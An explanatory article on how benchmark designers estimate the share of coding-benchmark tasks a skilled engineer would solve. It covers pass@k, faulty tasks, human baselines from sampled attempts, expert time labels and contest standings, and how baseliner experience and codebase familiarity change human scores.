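# Estimating how much of an AI coding benchmark a skilled engineer would solve

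## What the human upper bound is and why a coding benchmark needs one

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks whose answers are scored automatically. Researchers and companies give the tasks to an AI model and publish the percentage it solves. Readers often compare that percentage with what a competent human programmer would score. The human upper bound, used for this comparison, is the share of the tasks that a skilled engineer would solve under favourable, stated conditions. Some researchers measure a human score, called a human baseline, by having people known as baseliners attempt the tasks. Others infer the figure from a small sample or assume it.

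### How a benchmark scores a program

A task is one item of the benchmark: a written request for code, plus a way of scoring the answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced one of the best-known collections, HumanEval, to test an early OpenAI model named Codex. It has 164 hand-written tasks, each of which calls for one function in the programming language Python. HumanEval is history as a contest: leading models reached about 95% by 2024–2025, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), and it no longer separates them. But its tasks are short enough to show whole. Here is one, with the wording of the request simplified:

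```python
def count_distinct_characters(string: str) -> int:
    """Return the number of different characters, ignoring case.
    >>> count_distinct_characters('xyzXYZ')
    3
    >>> count_distinct_characters('Jerry')
    4
    """
```

The solver, human or model, sees these lines and writes the body of the function. The lines with arrows are examples, each followed by the correct answer. The copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, pairs each prompt with a reference solution, a set of tests and the name of the function that the tests call.

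The reference solution is the answer supplied with the task, usually written by a person. In this task it is one line, `return len(set(string.lower()))`, which converts the string to lower case and counts the distinct characters. The hidden tests are programs that run the submitted code and mark it pass or fail, and the solver cannot read them. This task has five, including one where the string is `'Jerry jERRY JeRRRY'` and the right answer is 5 because the space counts as a character. A program that ignored spaces would get both visible examples right but fail this test, and so score zero on the task.

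Coding benchmarks run tests instead of comparing answers with a reference solution because two programs can differ in every line and still do the same thing. Chen and colleagues checked a standard measure of textual similarity on Codex's answers and found that its values for correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. The reference solution is used instead to show that at least one program passes the tests.

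Benchmarks built from real software use the same scheme on a larger scale. In SWE-bench, the solver receives a whole codebase and the text of an issue, which is a bug report or feature request on the code-sharing site GitHub. The reference solution is the change that resolved the issue in the real project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two groups of tests, all of which a submission must pass. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, so it catches damage to the rest of the program. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, professional developers screened the original set for vague issue texts and poorly targeted tests before the subset was released.

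### One submission or many

A model usually gives different answers on different runs, so its result on a task is a probability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent submissions passes, so pass@1 is the chance that a single submission passes. The benchmark score is the mean over all tasks, and it depends heavily on k. On HumanEval, the largest Codex model had a pass@1 of 28.8% and a pass@100 of 72.3%.

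The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to generate k submissions per task and see whether any of them works, but the result varies a lot from one run of the experiment to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number n for each task (they used 200), counted the c that passed, and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\mathbb{E}}\left[\,1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,\right]$$

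Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean over tasks, and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k submissions that contain only failures. Suppose 2 of 10 submissions pass and k is 5. Of the 252 possible groups of five, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate for that task is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain pass rate. If fewer than k submissions failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

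The formula is unbiased. If p is the true chance that one submission passes, then k independent submissions all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Any particular group of k among the n submissions has the same chance of failing entirely, so the share of all-failing groups averages (1 − p)ᵏ. A simpler method puts the observed pass rate, 0.2, straight into 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, which gives 0.67. This method's estimates are too low on average because it amounts to drawing from the pool with replacement, where the same failed program can turn up twice and count as two independent failures.

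A high pass@100 is also less useful than it sounds. It counts a problem as solved if any of a hundred programs passes the tests, but a user would need to know the tests to pick out the one that works.

### What a human figure is for

*EvoCodeBench* (2026) points out that a pass rate of 80% is little help in judging whether a system is approaching, matching or exceeding typical human performance. A model that solves 60% of the tasks is excellent if skilled engineers would solve 55%, but poor if they would solve 98%. HumanEval was published without a measured human score. The closest its paper comes is a remark that a strong student fresh from an introductory course should solve more tasks than Codex did, which is plausible but leaves open whether the student would solve 40% or 100%.

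A human figure also helps explain why a model scores below 100%. A model at 60% has failed 40% of the tasks, either because it could not program well enough or because something is wrong with the tasks. If engineers solve 95% of the same set, they must have solved tasks worth at least 35 of the 40 points the model missed, so faulty tasks cannot be the main explanation. If engineers solve only 65%, that minimum falls to 5 points, and someone has to read the remaining tasks to find out whether they are faulty. OpenAI had to do that in February 2026 for SWE-bench Verified, where the best score had risen slowly from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Its reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they audited.

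A human score does not determine when to retire a benchmark. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reserves "saturated" for benchmarks on which the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. Models can pass the human level and still differ from one another, in which case the benchmark is still useful for comparing them.

### Four numbers with one name

Writers use "human performance" to mean at least four different quantities. The invented results below show how they differ. Three engineers each submit one solution to each of ten tasks. Task 9 is sound but hard, and all three fail it. Task 10 is faulty because its tests call a function by a name that appears nowhere in the task, so an honest solver could pass only by guessing the name.

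| Engineer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 60% |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – | 50% |
| Chloe | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | – | 40% |

| Quantity | How to get it from the results | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average engineer's score | mean of 60%, 50% and 40% | 50% |
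| Best individual's score | Ana's score | 60% |
| Share solved by at least one person | tasks 1 to 8 | 80% |
| Benchmark ceiling | every task except the faulty one | 90% |

A model that scored 70% would beat the average engineer by 20 points and the best engineer by 10, but it would fall 10 points short of what the three engineers solved between them and 20 short of the ceiling. Someone announcing the result could call the model superhuman or subhuman and cite accurate numbers for either claim.

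The average estimates what a typical engineer from this pool would achieve. The best individual's score is useful for checking whether a model outperforms the strongest person available, though with ten tasks Ana's lead over Ben is a single task and may be luck. The share of tasks solved by at least one person is evidence that those tasks are humanly possible, and it rises as the organisers recruit more people. Applying the pass@k formula to engineers instead of model submissions shows how fast it rises. On average, one engineer drawn at random from the three solves 50% of the tasks and a random pair solves 70%, while all three together solve 80%. Comparing that 80% with a model's pass@1 gives the human side three tries and the model one.

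The benchmark ceiling is the highest score an honest solver could reach, given that some tasks or tests are faulty. It depends on the tasks and tests, not on who attempts them. The definition specifies an honest solver because a model can exceed the ceiling if it saw the reference solutions in training. OpenAI suspected this when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor benchmark, are broken.

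Real data show the same spread. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) had members of the public attempt the 400 training puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test of visual pattern-finding in coloured grids. The average score was 59.9% on a first attempt and 76.2% within three, yet at least one person solved 98.8% of the puzzles. The paper calls that last figure "human best", although no individual could have achieved it, because each participant saw at most ten puzzles. For the sequel, ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task was solved by at least two people, while *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives a success rate of 62% over 13,405 human attempts, on a pool that included many items later dropped. The gap between individual and combined scores narrows when strong solvers find the tasks easy. Two people who tested the original private ARC set scored 97%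 and 98%, and 100% together.

The label on a published human baseline often doesn't make clear which quantity was measured. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) reviewed the human scores on popular tests of language understanding in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* One score was an average over annotators and most of the others were majority votes, often on a sample of 100 items, while the models were tested on the full set. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing AI experiments, explicitly defines its baseline as the best expert attempt on each task, with at least two experts attempting each one. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for benchmark designers, includes reporting how they measured human performance and whether the participants were an average or an expert group.

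The human upper bound is the share of tasks one engineer could solve working alone in good conditions. In the invented example, 50% may be too low if the three engineers were rushed or had no documentation. The 80% figure is too high unless a single engineer, given better conditions, could have found all eight solutions alone. The bound can't exceed 90%, because task 10 is broken and more time or documentation wouldn't fix it.

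### "Skilled engineer" and "well-specified"

A skilled engineer, for this purpose, is someone who writes software for a living, has several years of experience with the language and kind of work in the benchmark, and has not seen the solutions. Published studies are more specific. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR timed professionals who had about five years of relevant experience on average. It used those times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, written for the developers who screened SWE-bench, describe an experienced software engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the codebase. Such a person still lacks most of what someone who already works on the code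 knows and the task text does not say. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a very different reference group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education. That may suit a test of general cognition, but on a coding benchmark it would mostly measure how many adults can program.

A task is well-specified if a competent solver can use its text, its files and the permitted sources to learn everything the scoring requires. The character-counting task narrowly qualifies, since a careful reader will count the space. It would not qualify if a hidden test required an error message for an empty string, because the request doesn't mention one and a good program would fail. OpenAI had its annotators grade issue texts from 0, where it is clear what a successful solution requires, to 3, where it is almost impossible to understand the request without further information.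 They were to imagine an engineer who has the issue text and the full codebase but cannot ask questions or see the tests. A separate scale, also from 0 to 3, covered whether the tests would accept every reasonable solution. This second scale matters because overly narrow tests can reject good programs even when the request is clear.

### What an estimate has to fix

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends that people work under the same conditions as the model, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for a description of the participants and their resources, and for a reason whenever the human summary figure is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's. For a coding benchmark, an estimate of the human upper bound has to fix five things:

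- **Who:** the engineers' skill and experience, their number, and their familiarity with the codebase.
- **With what sources:** the extent of lookup, meaning the use of documentation, search engines or other references during the task.
- **How many attempts:** the number of submissions per task, and what the engineer learns after a failed one.
- **How long:** the time limit, and the treatment of people who give up.
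- **Scored how:** the tests, the handling of faulty tasks, and the choice among the average, the best individual and the share solved by at least one person.

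## How benchmark designers arrive at a human score

Designers get a human score for a coding benchmark in one of five ways, which the table lists from the weakest evidence to the strongest. The cheapest does not require anyone to attempt a task, and the most thorough can take more than a thousand hours of paid work.

| Method | Cost | What it takes for granted | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
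| Infer a score near 100% from the reference solutions | nothing | one engineer could have written them all | to show that each task has an answer |
| Ask experts how hard each task is | minutes per task | experts can predict results they never see | to sort tasks by difficulty |
| Have people attempt a sample | tens of hours | the sample resembles the other tasks | for one overall score |
| Have people attempt every task | hundreds of hours or more | the participants resemble the engineers of interest | to compare people and models task by task |
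| Use contest standings | little, since the contestants have already done the work | the contestants and the rules suit the comparison | for benchmarks made of contest problems |

Contest standings come last because thousands of motivated people may attempt the same new problems under enforced rules, which no benchmark designer could afford to arrange. But standings apply only to contest problems, so for ordinary software work the best evidence comes from engineers attempting the benchmark's own tasks.

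### Inferring a score from the reference solutions

Chen and colleagues reported no human pass rate for HumanEval, and Hou and Ji (2024) left the benchmark out of *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code* for that reason. Neither paper assumed a human score at or near 100%, though HumanEval is an obvious candidate for that assumption because people wrote its reference solutions and all of them pass the tests.

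Although somebody has solved each task, one engineer might not be able to solve them all. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from twelve open-source projects, and nearly half come from the web framework Django (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). An engineer who could fix every Django issue but only half of the others would score about 75%. METR found a similar gap in real attempts in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It confirmed that every task was possible by having someone complete it at least once, but only 286 of 558 timed attempts on the longer tasks succeeded, partly because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early.

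Whoever wrote a reference solution also has an advantage over anyone who tries the task later. In SWE-bench, the solution and the new tests come from the same pull request (a set of changes that a contributor proposes to a project), so the tests check for the behaviour that this contributor chose.

Some reference solutions are wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) compared HumanEval's solutions with new ones on automatically generated inputs and found 18 defects, affecting 11% of the tasks. Ten solutions had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the faulty solutions, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999. By this stricter standard, the people who wrote HumanEval solved about 89% of its tasks.

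### Asking experts how long a task would take

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark for faults and estimate how long each would take. Three developers labelled each task. OpenAI told them to assume an engineer who had spent a few hours with the codebase, and to count the time needed to understand the problem, work out a solution and write the code. If the issue text was too vague to work from, they were to imagine that someone had clarified it.

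They chose among four bands. The shares and average code changes below are from Brand and Denain.

| Time band | Example in the instructions | Share of SWE-bench Verified | Average lines changed by the reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | adding some assertions to a function | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | a small change that needs some thought | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | substantially rewriting a function or editing several files | 8% | 50 |
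| Over 4 hours | an esoteric issue that needs a lot of research | 3 tasks | – |

These labels can't be turned into a human score without also guessing what share of the tasks in each time band engineers would solve. They give the time a task takes an engineer who solves it, and OpenAI expected a typical engineer to solve fewer than 100% of the tasks. Suppose engineers solve 99% of the tasks in the shortest band, 95% in the next and 85% of those over an hour. Weighting each rate by the band's share of the benchmark gives a score of about 96%. Rates of 95%, 85% and 60% are also compatible with the labels, and they give a score of about 87%.

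The times also look too short for the easiest tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a check in which METR had contractors attempt six SWE-bench Verified tasks. Four were labelled "under 15 minutes" and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. That is more than eight times the 3.9 minutes METR had used for this band in its calculations, which converted each band into a single time. The other two tasks were labelled one to four hours, and each took between two and three hours, as predicted.

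Familiarity probably explains some of the difference. The annotators were imagining an engineer who had already spent hours in the codebase, whereas METR describes its contractors as lacking that context. Hindsight may also contribute, because the annotators could see the reference solution, and a five-line fix looks quicker when the solution is already known.

Brand and Denain object that six tasks are only about 1% of the benchmark, too few for strong conclusions, and that METR did not specify how well its engineers knew each project. The check certainly can't show whether the true factor is three or eight. But if 90% of the "under 15 minutes" labels were right for contractors like these, three overruns in four tasks would happen less than once in 200 such checks. The labels probably underestimate how long the easiest tasks take outsiders, by an unknown amount.

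Labels like these are more useful for ranking tasks. The average code change grows from 5 lines to 14 to 50 across the first three bands, which is some evidence that the longer tasks are harder. This evidence is limited because the annotators could see how long each solution was, and their instructions listed a change of more than 100 lines as a sign of the top band. A designer can still use the bands to make sure a sample includes hard tasks.

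### Having people attempt a sample

BigCodeBench is a set of Python tasks that use many different software libraries. It has no human baseline for the full set, according to a member of BigCode, the organisation behind it. The member was replying to a question from Ouz-G in *Human baseline*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, and added that experienced programmers can achieve a 97% pass rate on a sampled subset. Writers often quote that 97% as the benchmark's human score.

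A sample of tasks is a good way to measure a human score if the tasks are chosen at random. Suppose people attempt a tenth of a benchmark and pass 97% of those tasks. If nothing is known about how the organisers chose them, the score on the whole benchmark could be anywhere from 9.7%, if people would fail everything else, to 99.7%, if they would pass everything else. Random selection makes both extremes very unlikely, because a hard task is as likely to be chosen as an easy one. If the organisers picked tasks that looked clear or quick, or let the programmers choose, the 97% applies only to those tasks.

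Anyone who quotes the BigCodeBench figure should therefore say how many tasks were in the sample, how the organisers chose them, how much time the programmers had and which references they could use. They should also say whether 97% was the average programmer's score or the combined result of several.

Designers should score the model on the same tasks that people attempted, which only requires recalculating its score on that sample. A model that passes 60% of the full benchmark might pass 70% of the sampled tasks because they happen to be easier. Comparing its 60% with the human score of 97% would then overstate its shortfall by ten points. Declerck and colleagues found this mismatch in tests of language understanding.

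Difficulty labels help designers choose a sample of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 45 tasks labelled at more than an hour. A random sample of 50 tasks would include four or five of them on average but could easily include only two, and the human score on hard tasks would then depend on two results. A designer can instead draw 15 tasks at random from those labelled at more than an hour and 35 from the rest, score each group separately, and give the long tasks a weight of 9% in the total, which is their share of the benchmark.

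One attempt at each of the 500 tasks would take roughly 400 hours, while a random sample of 50 would take about 40. These estimates use METR's check for two of the difficulty bands, which gives an average of about 46 minutes for the shortest band and a little over two hours for the one-to-four-hour band. For the other two bands, they use label-based figures of 30 minutes and 8 hours. Both totals could be well off, since nobody timed the band assigned 30 minutes, which holds half the tasks.

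### Having people attempt every task

At three attempts per task, those 400 hours become 1,200. The designer then has a human result for every task, with no risk of an unlucky sample, and can list the tasks that people pass and the model fails, which an overall score doesn't show. Even well-funded projects may not test people on every task. METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and still relied on researchers' estimates for 21 of its 169 tasks.

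The method is most practical when tasks are short. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) used it for a benchmark of visual and spatial puzzles that people should find easy. Four people attempted each of 315 candidate puzzles with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and nobody attempted a puzzle that they had written or reviewed. A separate reviewer graded the answers and recorded whether each failure was due to the person's error or a fault in the puzzle. A coding benchmark could do the same to distinguish failures on faulty tasks from failures on hard ones.

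The individual answers were right 80.3% of the time. The designers then dropped every puzzle that fewer than three of the four people had solved and cut the remainder to a final 136, on which accuracy was 90.8%. The whole ten-point increase came from removing puzzles that people tended to fail. According to the published counts, 251 of the original 315 puzzles met the three-out-of-four rule, and accuracy on those was already 90.8%, compared with about 39% on the other 64.

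Dropping the puzzles is reasonable if they were ambiguous. If they were fair but hard, dropping them inflated the human score and biases any comparison with a model, because nobody removed the puzzles that the model failed. The filter also makes a human score below 75% impossible on the final set, regardless of who the four people are. A designer can avoid the problem by having one group filter the tasks and another supply the score. The second group would probably score somewhat lower, since some puzzles will have passed the filter because of a lucky answer.

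The same thing can happen with software tasks. METR wrote 71 tasks that each take less than a minute, such as picking the file most likely to hold a password, and excluded those that more than one baseliner failed. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at the remaining 66 tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* uses these tasks mainly to measure how long people take, so the filter does little harm there. It would matter much more if someone quoted the 95% as a human score.

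Four hundred hours of tasks would take one person ten working weeks, so designers who want every task attempted usually divide the tasks among many people. The average across those people is still a fair estimate of what one of them would score on the whole benchmark. The best individual's score can't be measured when the tasks are divided, because no one person attempts them all.

### Using contest standings

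In a programming contest, everyone gets the same new problems and the same fixed time, and automatic tests check which programs are correct. Contests on LeetCode, a popular practice site, have four problems and rank entrants by the problems they solved, the number of attempts they needed and the time they took. An entrant at the 85th percentile finished ahead of 85% of the field.

A rating combines results from several contests. Many sites use a version of the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one contestant finishes ahead of the other:

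$$P(\text{A finishes ahead of B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A lead of 200 points gives A a 76% chance of finishing ahead, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After each contest the site raises the ratings of people who did better than the formula predicted and lowers the others.

Percentiles and ratings measure position within a group, so they do not translate directly into a share of tasks solved. Hou and Ji found that more than 40% of human entrants failed even the easiest task in a contest, so an entrant who solved only that task would rank above them.

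Their study is too old to show what current models can do, but it shows how to set up such a comparison. They ran GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on past contests from LeetCode and a similar site, GeeksforGeeks, and worked out where it would have ranked. It placed above the 85th percentile in 21 of 26 contests. They used only contests held after the model's stated training cutoff, because GPT-4 had solved every older task within five attempts but far fewer of the newer ones. They allowed it five attempts per task and passed back the error messages, while human entrants could submit as often as they liked. They also criticised the use of LeetCode's published acceptance rate as a human score, since it counts every submission and many are copies of published solutions.

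Open contests attract beginners as well as experts, so the human scores can be very low. *COMPASS* (2025) takes its human percentiles from 393,150 contest submissions on Codility, a site for testing programmers. On one task, `even_sums_game`, the mean score was 12.9% and the median was zero. A model could beat most of those submissions and still be far worse than a skilled engineer.

Elite contests have the opposite problem, because their contestants have trained for years on puzzles that most professional engineers seldom see. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer for five hours (Arizona State University, *ASU’s ICPC team closes World Finals with Highest Honors*). In the 2025 finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11 (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top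 collegiate programming contest*). Google's system solved 10, including one that no human team solved, so the best human team solved every problem that any human team did.

Later systems have beaten the best humans by wider margins. At the 2026 finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, an OpenAI system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300 (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. The top contestant scored 498.27 (83%) and a gold medal required 361.12 (60%), so a system that scored 70% would have won gold but finished well behind the top contestant.

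Contest rules equalise time but not effort. Three students sharing one computer can write only one program at a time, whereas OpenAI's ICPC entry used a group of models to generate candidate solutions, with one of them choosing what to submit. The amount of computing a system does within the time limit can greatly change its result. On the 2025 Olympiad problems, the smaller of Ginsburg's two trained models scored 291 points. With a procedure that repeatedly generated, evaluated and revised solutions, it scored 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

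Contests also allow resubmission. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the ICPC system solved 11 problems on the first try and the hardest on the ninth. With only one submission per problem, it would have scored 11 out of 12. The human teams could also resubmit, so their scores might have been lower under that rule too. A human score of 11 would therefore not be a fair figure to compare with a model's pass@1.

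Contest scores are a poor guide to the human upper bound because contests limit time and materials, while the upper bound assumes favourable conditions. A team has five hours to solve twelve problems, an average of 25 minutes per problem. OpenAI's system could run its code but had no internet access, which is a sensible rule for a contest but would be unusual for an engineer at work. With more time and a search engine, the team that solved 11 problems might have solved the twelfth.

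Some contests no longer measure unaided people. ISUCON, a Japanese contest, gives entrants eight hours to make a web service run as fast as possible, and in 2026 its organisers did not restrict AI use. In *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, whywaita (2026) explains that the problem setters included far more elements than in earlier years because they expected entrants to cope. The standings rank people together with any coding agents they used, so they can't provide a baseline for an unaided engineer.

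## Choosing the engineers

To measure a human score, a designer can recruit students, professional contractors, specialists in the subject of each task, or the code's maintainers. The score usually rises in that order. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria et al., 2026) measured the effect of experience among 48 people who had to work out, without the source code, what two compiled programs did. On the program that each person analysed without AI help, the 24 self-described experts, who had about six years of experience, scored an average of 4.79 points out of 8. The 24 novices, who had about two years, averaged 3.12. A designer who recruited only the novices would have reported a human score of 39% instead of the experts' 60%.

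Contractors are experienced professionals, but they usually don't know the codebase at first, so they solve fewer tasks and take longer. Specialists do better on tasks in their own field. Maintainers should do best, but their scores can be too high when the tasks come from a project's past issues, because a maintainer who wrote or reviewed the original fix may remember it.

### What familiarity with the code is worth

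*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes an experiment in which METR compared contractors with maintainers on real work from one of METR's own repositories. METR took five recent issues whose fixes the models could not have seen in training, and split one that contained two unrelated requests, making six tasks. It recorded how long the maintainers took, had contractors attempt the tasks, and ran three 2024 models on each task at least five times.

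Maintainers graded the solutions by hand, as they would review a colleague's code. A change scored 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if it had trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor corrections before merging, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. METR also tried contractors as graders, but their grades agreed with one another much less than the maintainers' did (correlations of 50–60%, against 88–91%).

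| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 min | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

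On the four tasks with times for both groups, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Issue 1 was a data pipeline crash with a "no such file or directory" error. The maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and the contractor in 81, and both got full marks. Issue 8 was a one-sentence report that a statistical procedure did not reweight runs. The maintainer dealt with it in 20 minutes, while the contractor spent 113 minutes on a change that still needed corrections. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools and methods. One asked what DVC, a program for managing data pipelines, was.

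How much the choice of engineers affects a human score depends on the time limit. With an hour per task, the contractors would have finished none of these four tasks, while the maintainers needed at most 20 minutes. With no limit, the contractors solved three of the four, counting any change fit to merge as a success.

METR concluded that the models' results fitted the difficulty implied by contractors' times better than the difficulty implied by maintainers' times. The size of the difference can be worked out from the models' 50% time horizons on METR's main tasks, which were 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 for o1. Time horizons at an 80% success rate were roughly a fifth as long. A curve through both points gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes:

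$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{0.86}}$$

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon. For o1 on issue 1, the predicted chance of success is 35% using the contractor's time of 81 minutes and 85% using the maintainer's time of 5 minutes. The next table shows these predictions averaged over the four tasks that have both times.

| Model | Actual average score | Predicted from contractors' times | Predicted from maintainers' times |
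|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 13% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 28% | 76% |
| o1 | 43% | 33% | 80% |

The predictions from contractors' times are all within about 10 points of the actual scores, while those from maintainers' times are too high by 37 to 46 points. The comparison is rough, since the actual scores include partial credit and the predictions don't. Issue 11 accounts for a lot of the difference. It required simple comments in ten Python files, which took a maintainer five minutes. The models almost never earned any credit for it in about 30 runs.

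Four tasks from one repository can't establish a general ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times. Each contractor time in the table is a single figure, so one slow or badly matched person could have doubled a ratio. The contractor on the second part of issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of the task, and 113 minutes of work on issue 8 did not produce an acceptable fix. Contractors' times also predict a model's average score much better than its scores on individual tasks. Issue 11 and the second part of issue 9 took contractors 93 and 69 minutes, yet o1 scored 0.85 on one and 0 on the other.

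The contractors and the models also failed for different reasons. METR found that the models knew the tools that puzzled the contractors but struggled to work within a large codebase. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The gap between the two groups of people is the more lasting result, and it is large enough that a human baseline means little unless readers are told how well the participants knew the code.

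METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project. That is usually the right comparison for a benchmark score, because a model also starts without the project's unwritten knowledge. OpenAI's annotators had to imagine an engineer who had spent a few hours in the codebase, which falls between a freelancer and a maintainer. Maintainers are the right reference for a company deciding whether a model could take over work its own staff do.

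### Specialists or generalists

Knowledge of the subject matters as well as knowledge of the codebase. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that use 139 software libraries in seven domains, including computation, visualisation and networking, according to *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024). Few engineers know all of them well, and one who writes network services may never have drawn a chart in Python.

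Suppose a benchmark covers seven domains equally, and every engineer solves 95% of the tasks in their own domain and 70% of the tasks in the other six. One engineer attempting the whole benchmark will score about 74%. Seven specialists, each attempting only the tasks in their own domain, will together score 95%. The 21-point difference comes entirely from how the designer assigned the tasks.

Both designs are fair, but they measure different things. Assigning tasks to specialists compares a model with the person a company would normally choose for each job. Giving every task to one generalist measures how much a single engineer could do alone, which is what the human upper bound is meant to capture. The generalist's score will still be too low if the engineer has no documentation for unfamiliar libraries. The specialists' score is too high for a single engineer unless one person with documentation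 could match the specialists in every domain. A designer who has both scores can treat them as the ends of a range.

Matching people to tasks is easiest when each task belongs to one field. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, assigned biologists, chemists and physicists to questions in their own subfields so that a lack of relevant training wouldn't lower the human score. Software tasks often span several fields. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) notes that BigCodeBench tasks frequently call functions from several libraries. If a task requires downloading encrypted data and plotting it, an encryption specialist may fail at the plotting.

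METR tried to match its contractors to suitable tasks but doubted that it had always succeeded. About half of the human attempts in its main set of longer attempts succeeded, and METR gave insufficient expertise as one reason for the failures. Such a failure lowers the human score even though another engineer might have found the task routine.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work in unfamiliar codebases, shows how a designer could match engineers to tasks. It recruited task authors in four areas: compilers and language tools; systems and networking; databases and storage; and infrastructure. Seventeen of them wrote the final 100 tasks. They did not provide a human baseline, but they could attempt tasks that others in their area had written, which would give specialist scores without recruiting more engineers.

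Baseliners need coding skill as well as subject expertise if the answer has to be a program. Those for *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological tasks solved largely by writing code, had doctorates in biology and at least two years of programming experience. Their scores varied considerably, which the designers attributed to differences in motivation, biological knowledge and coding ability. The designers also suspected that the format had lowered the scores, because biologists would normally use a dedicated DNA design tool for some of the tasks. They acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of an expert and that other groups would score differently.

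Specialists are also expensive. *TasteVal* recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of their tasks and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. Each human attempt cost $9,123 on average, including computing and salary at $119 an hour. At that price, one attempt at each of 500 tasks would cost more than $4.5 million. A typical coding benchmark would cost far less because most coding tasks are much shorter, but the expense helps explain why designers often settle for one or two people per task.

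### The average engineer or the best one

If only one engineer attempts each task, a failure is hard to interpret. The task may be hard, or the engineer may have overlooked something that most others would notice. Having a second and third engineer attempt the task helps distinguish these cases. Adding engineers from the same pool makes the average score more reliable without biasing it. It also raises the best score, partly because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional and partly because of luck.

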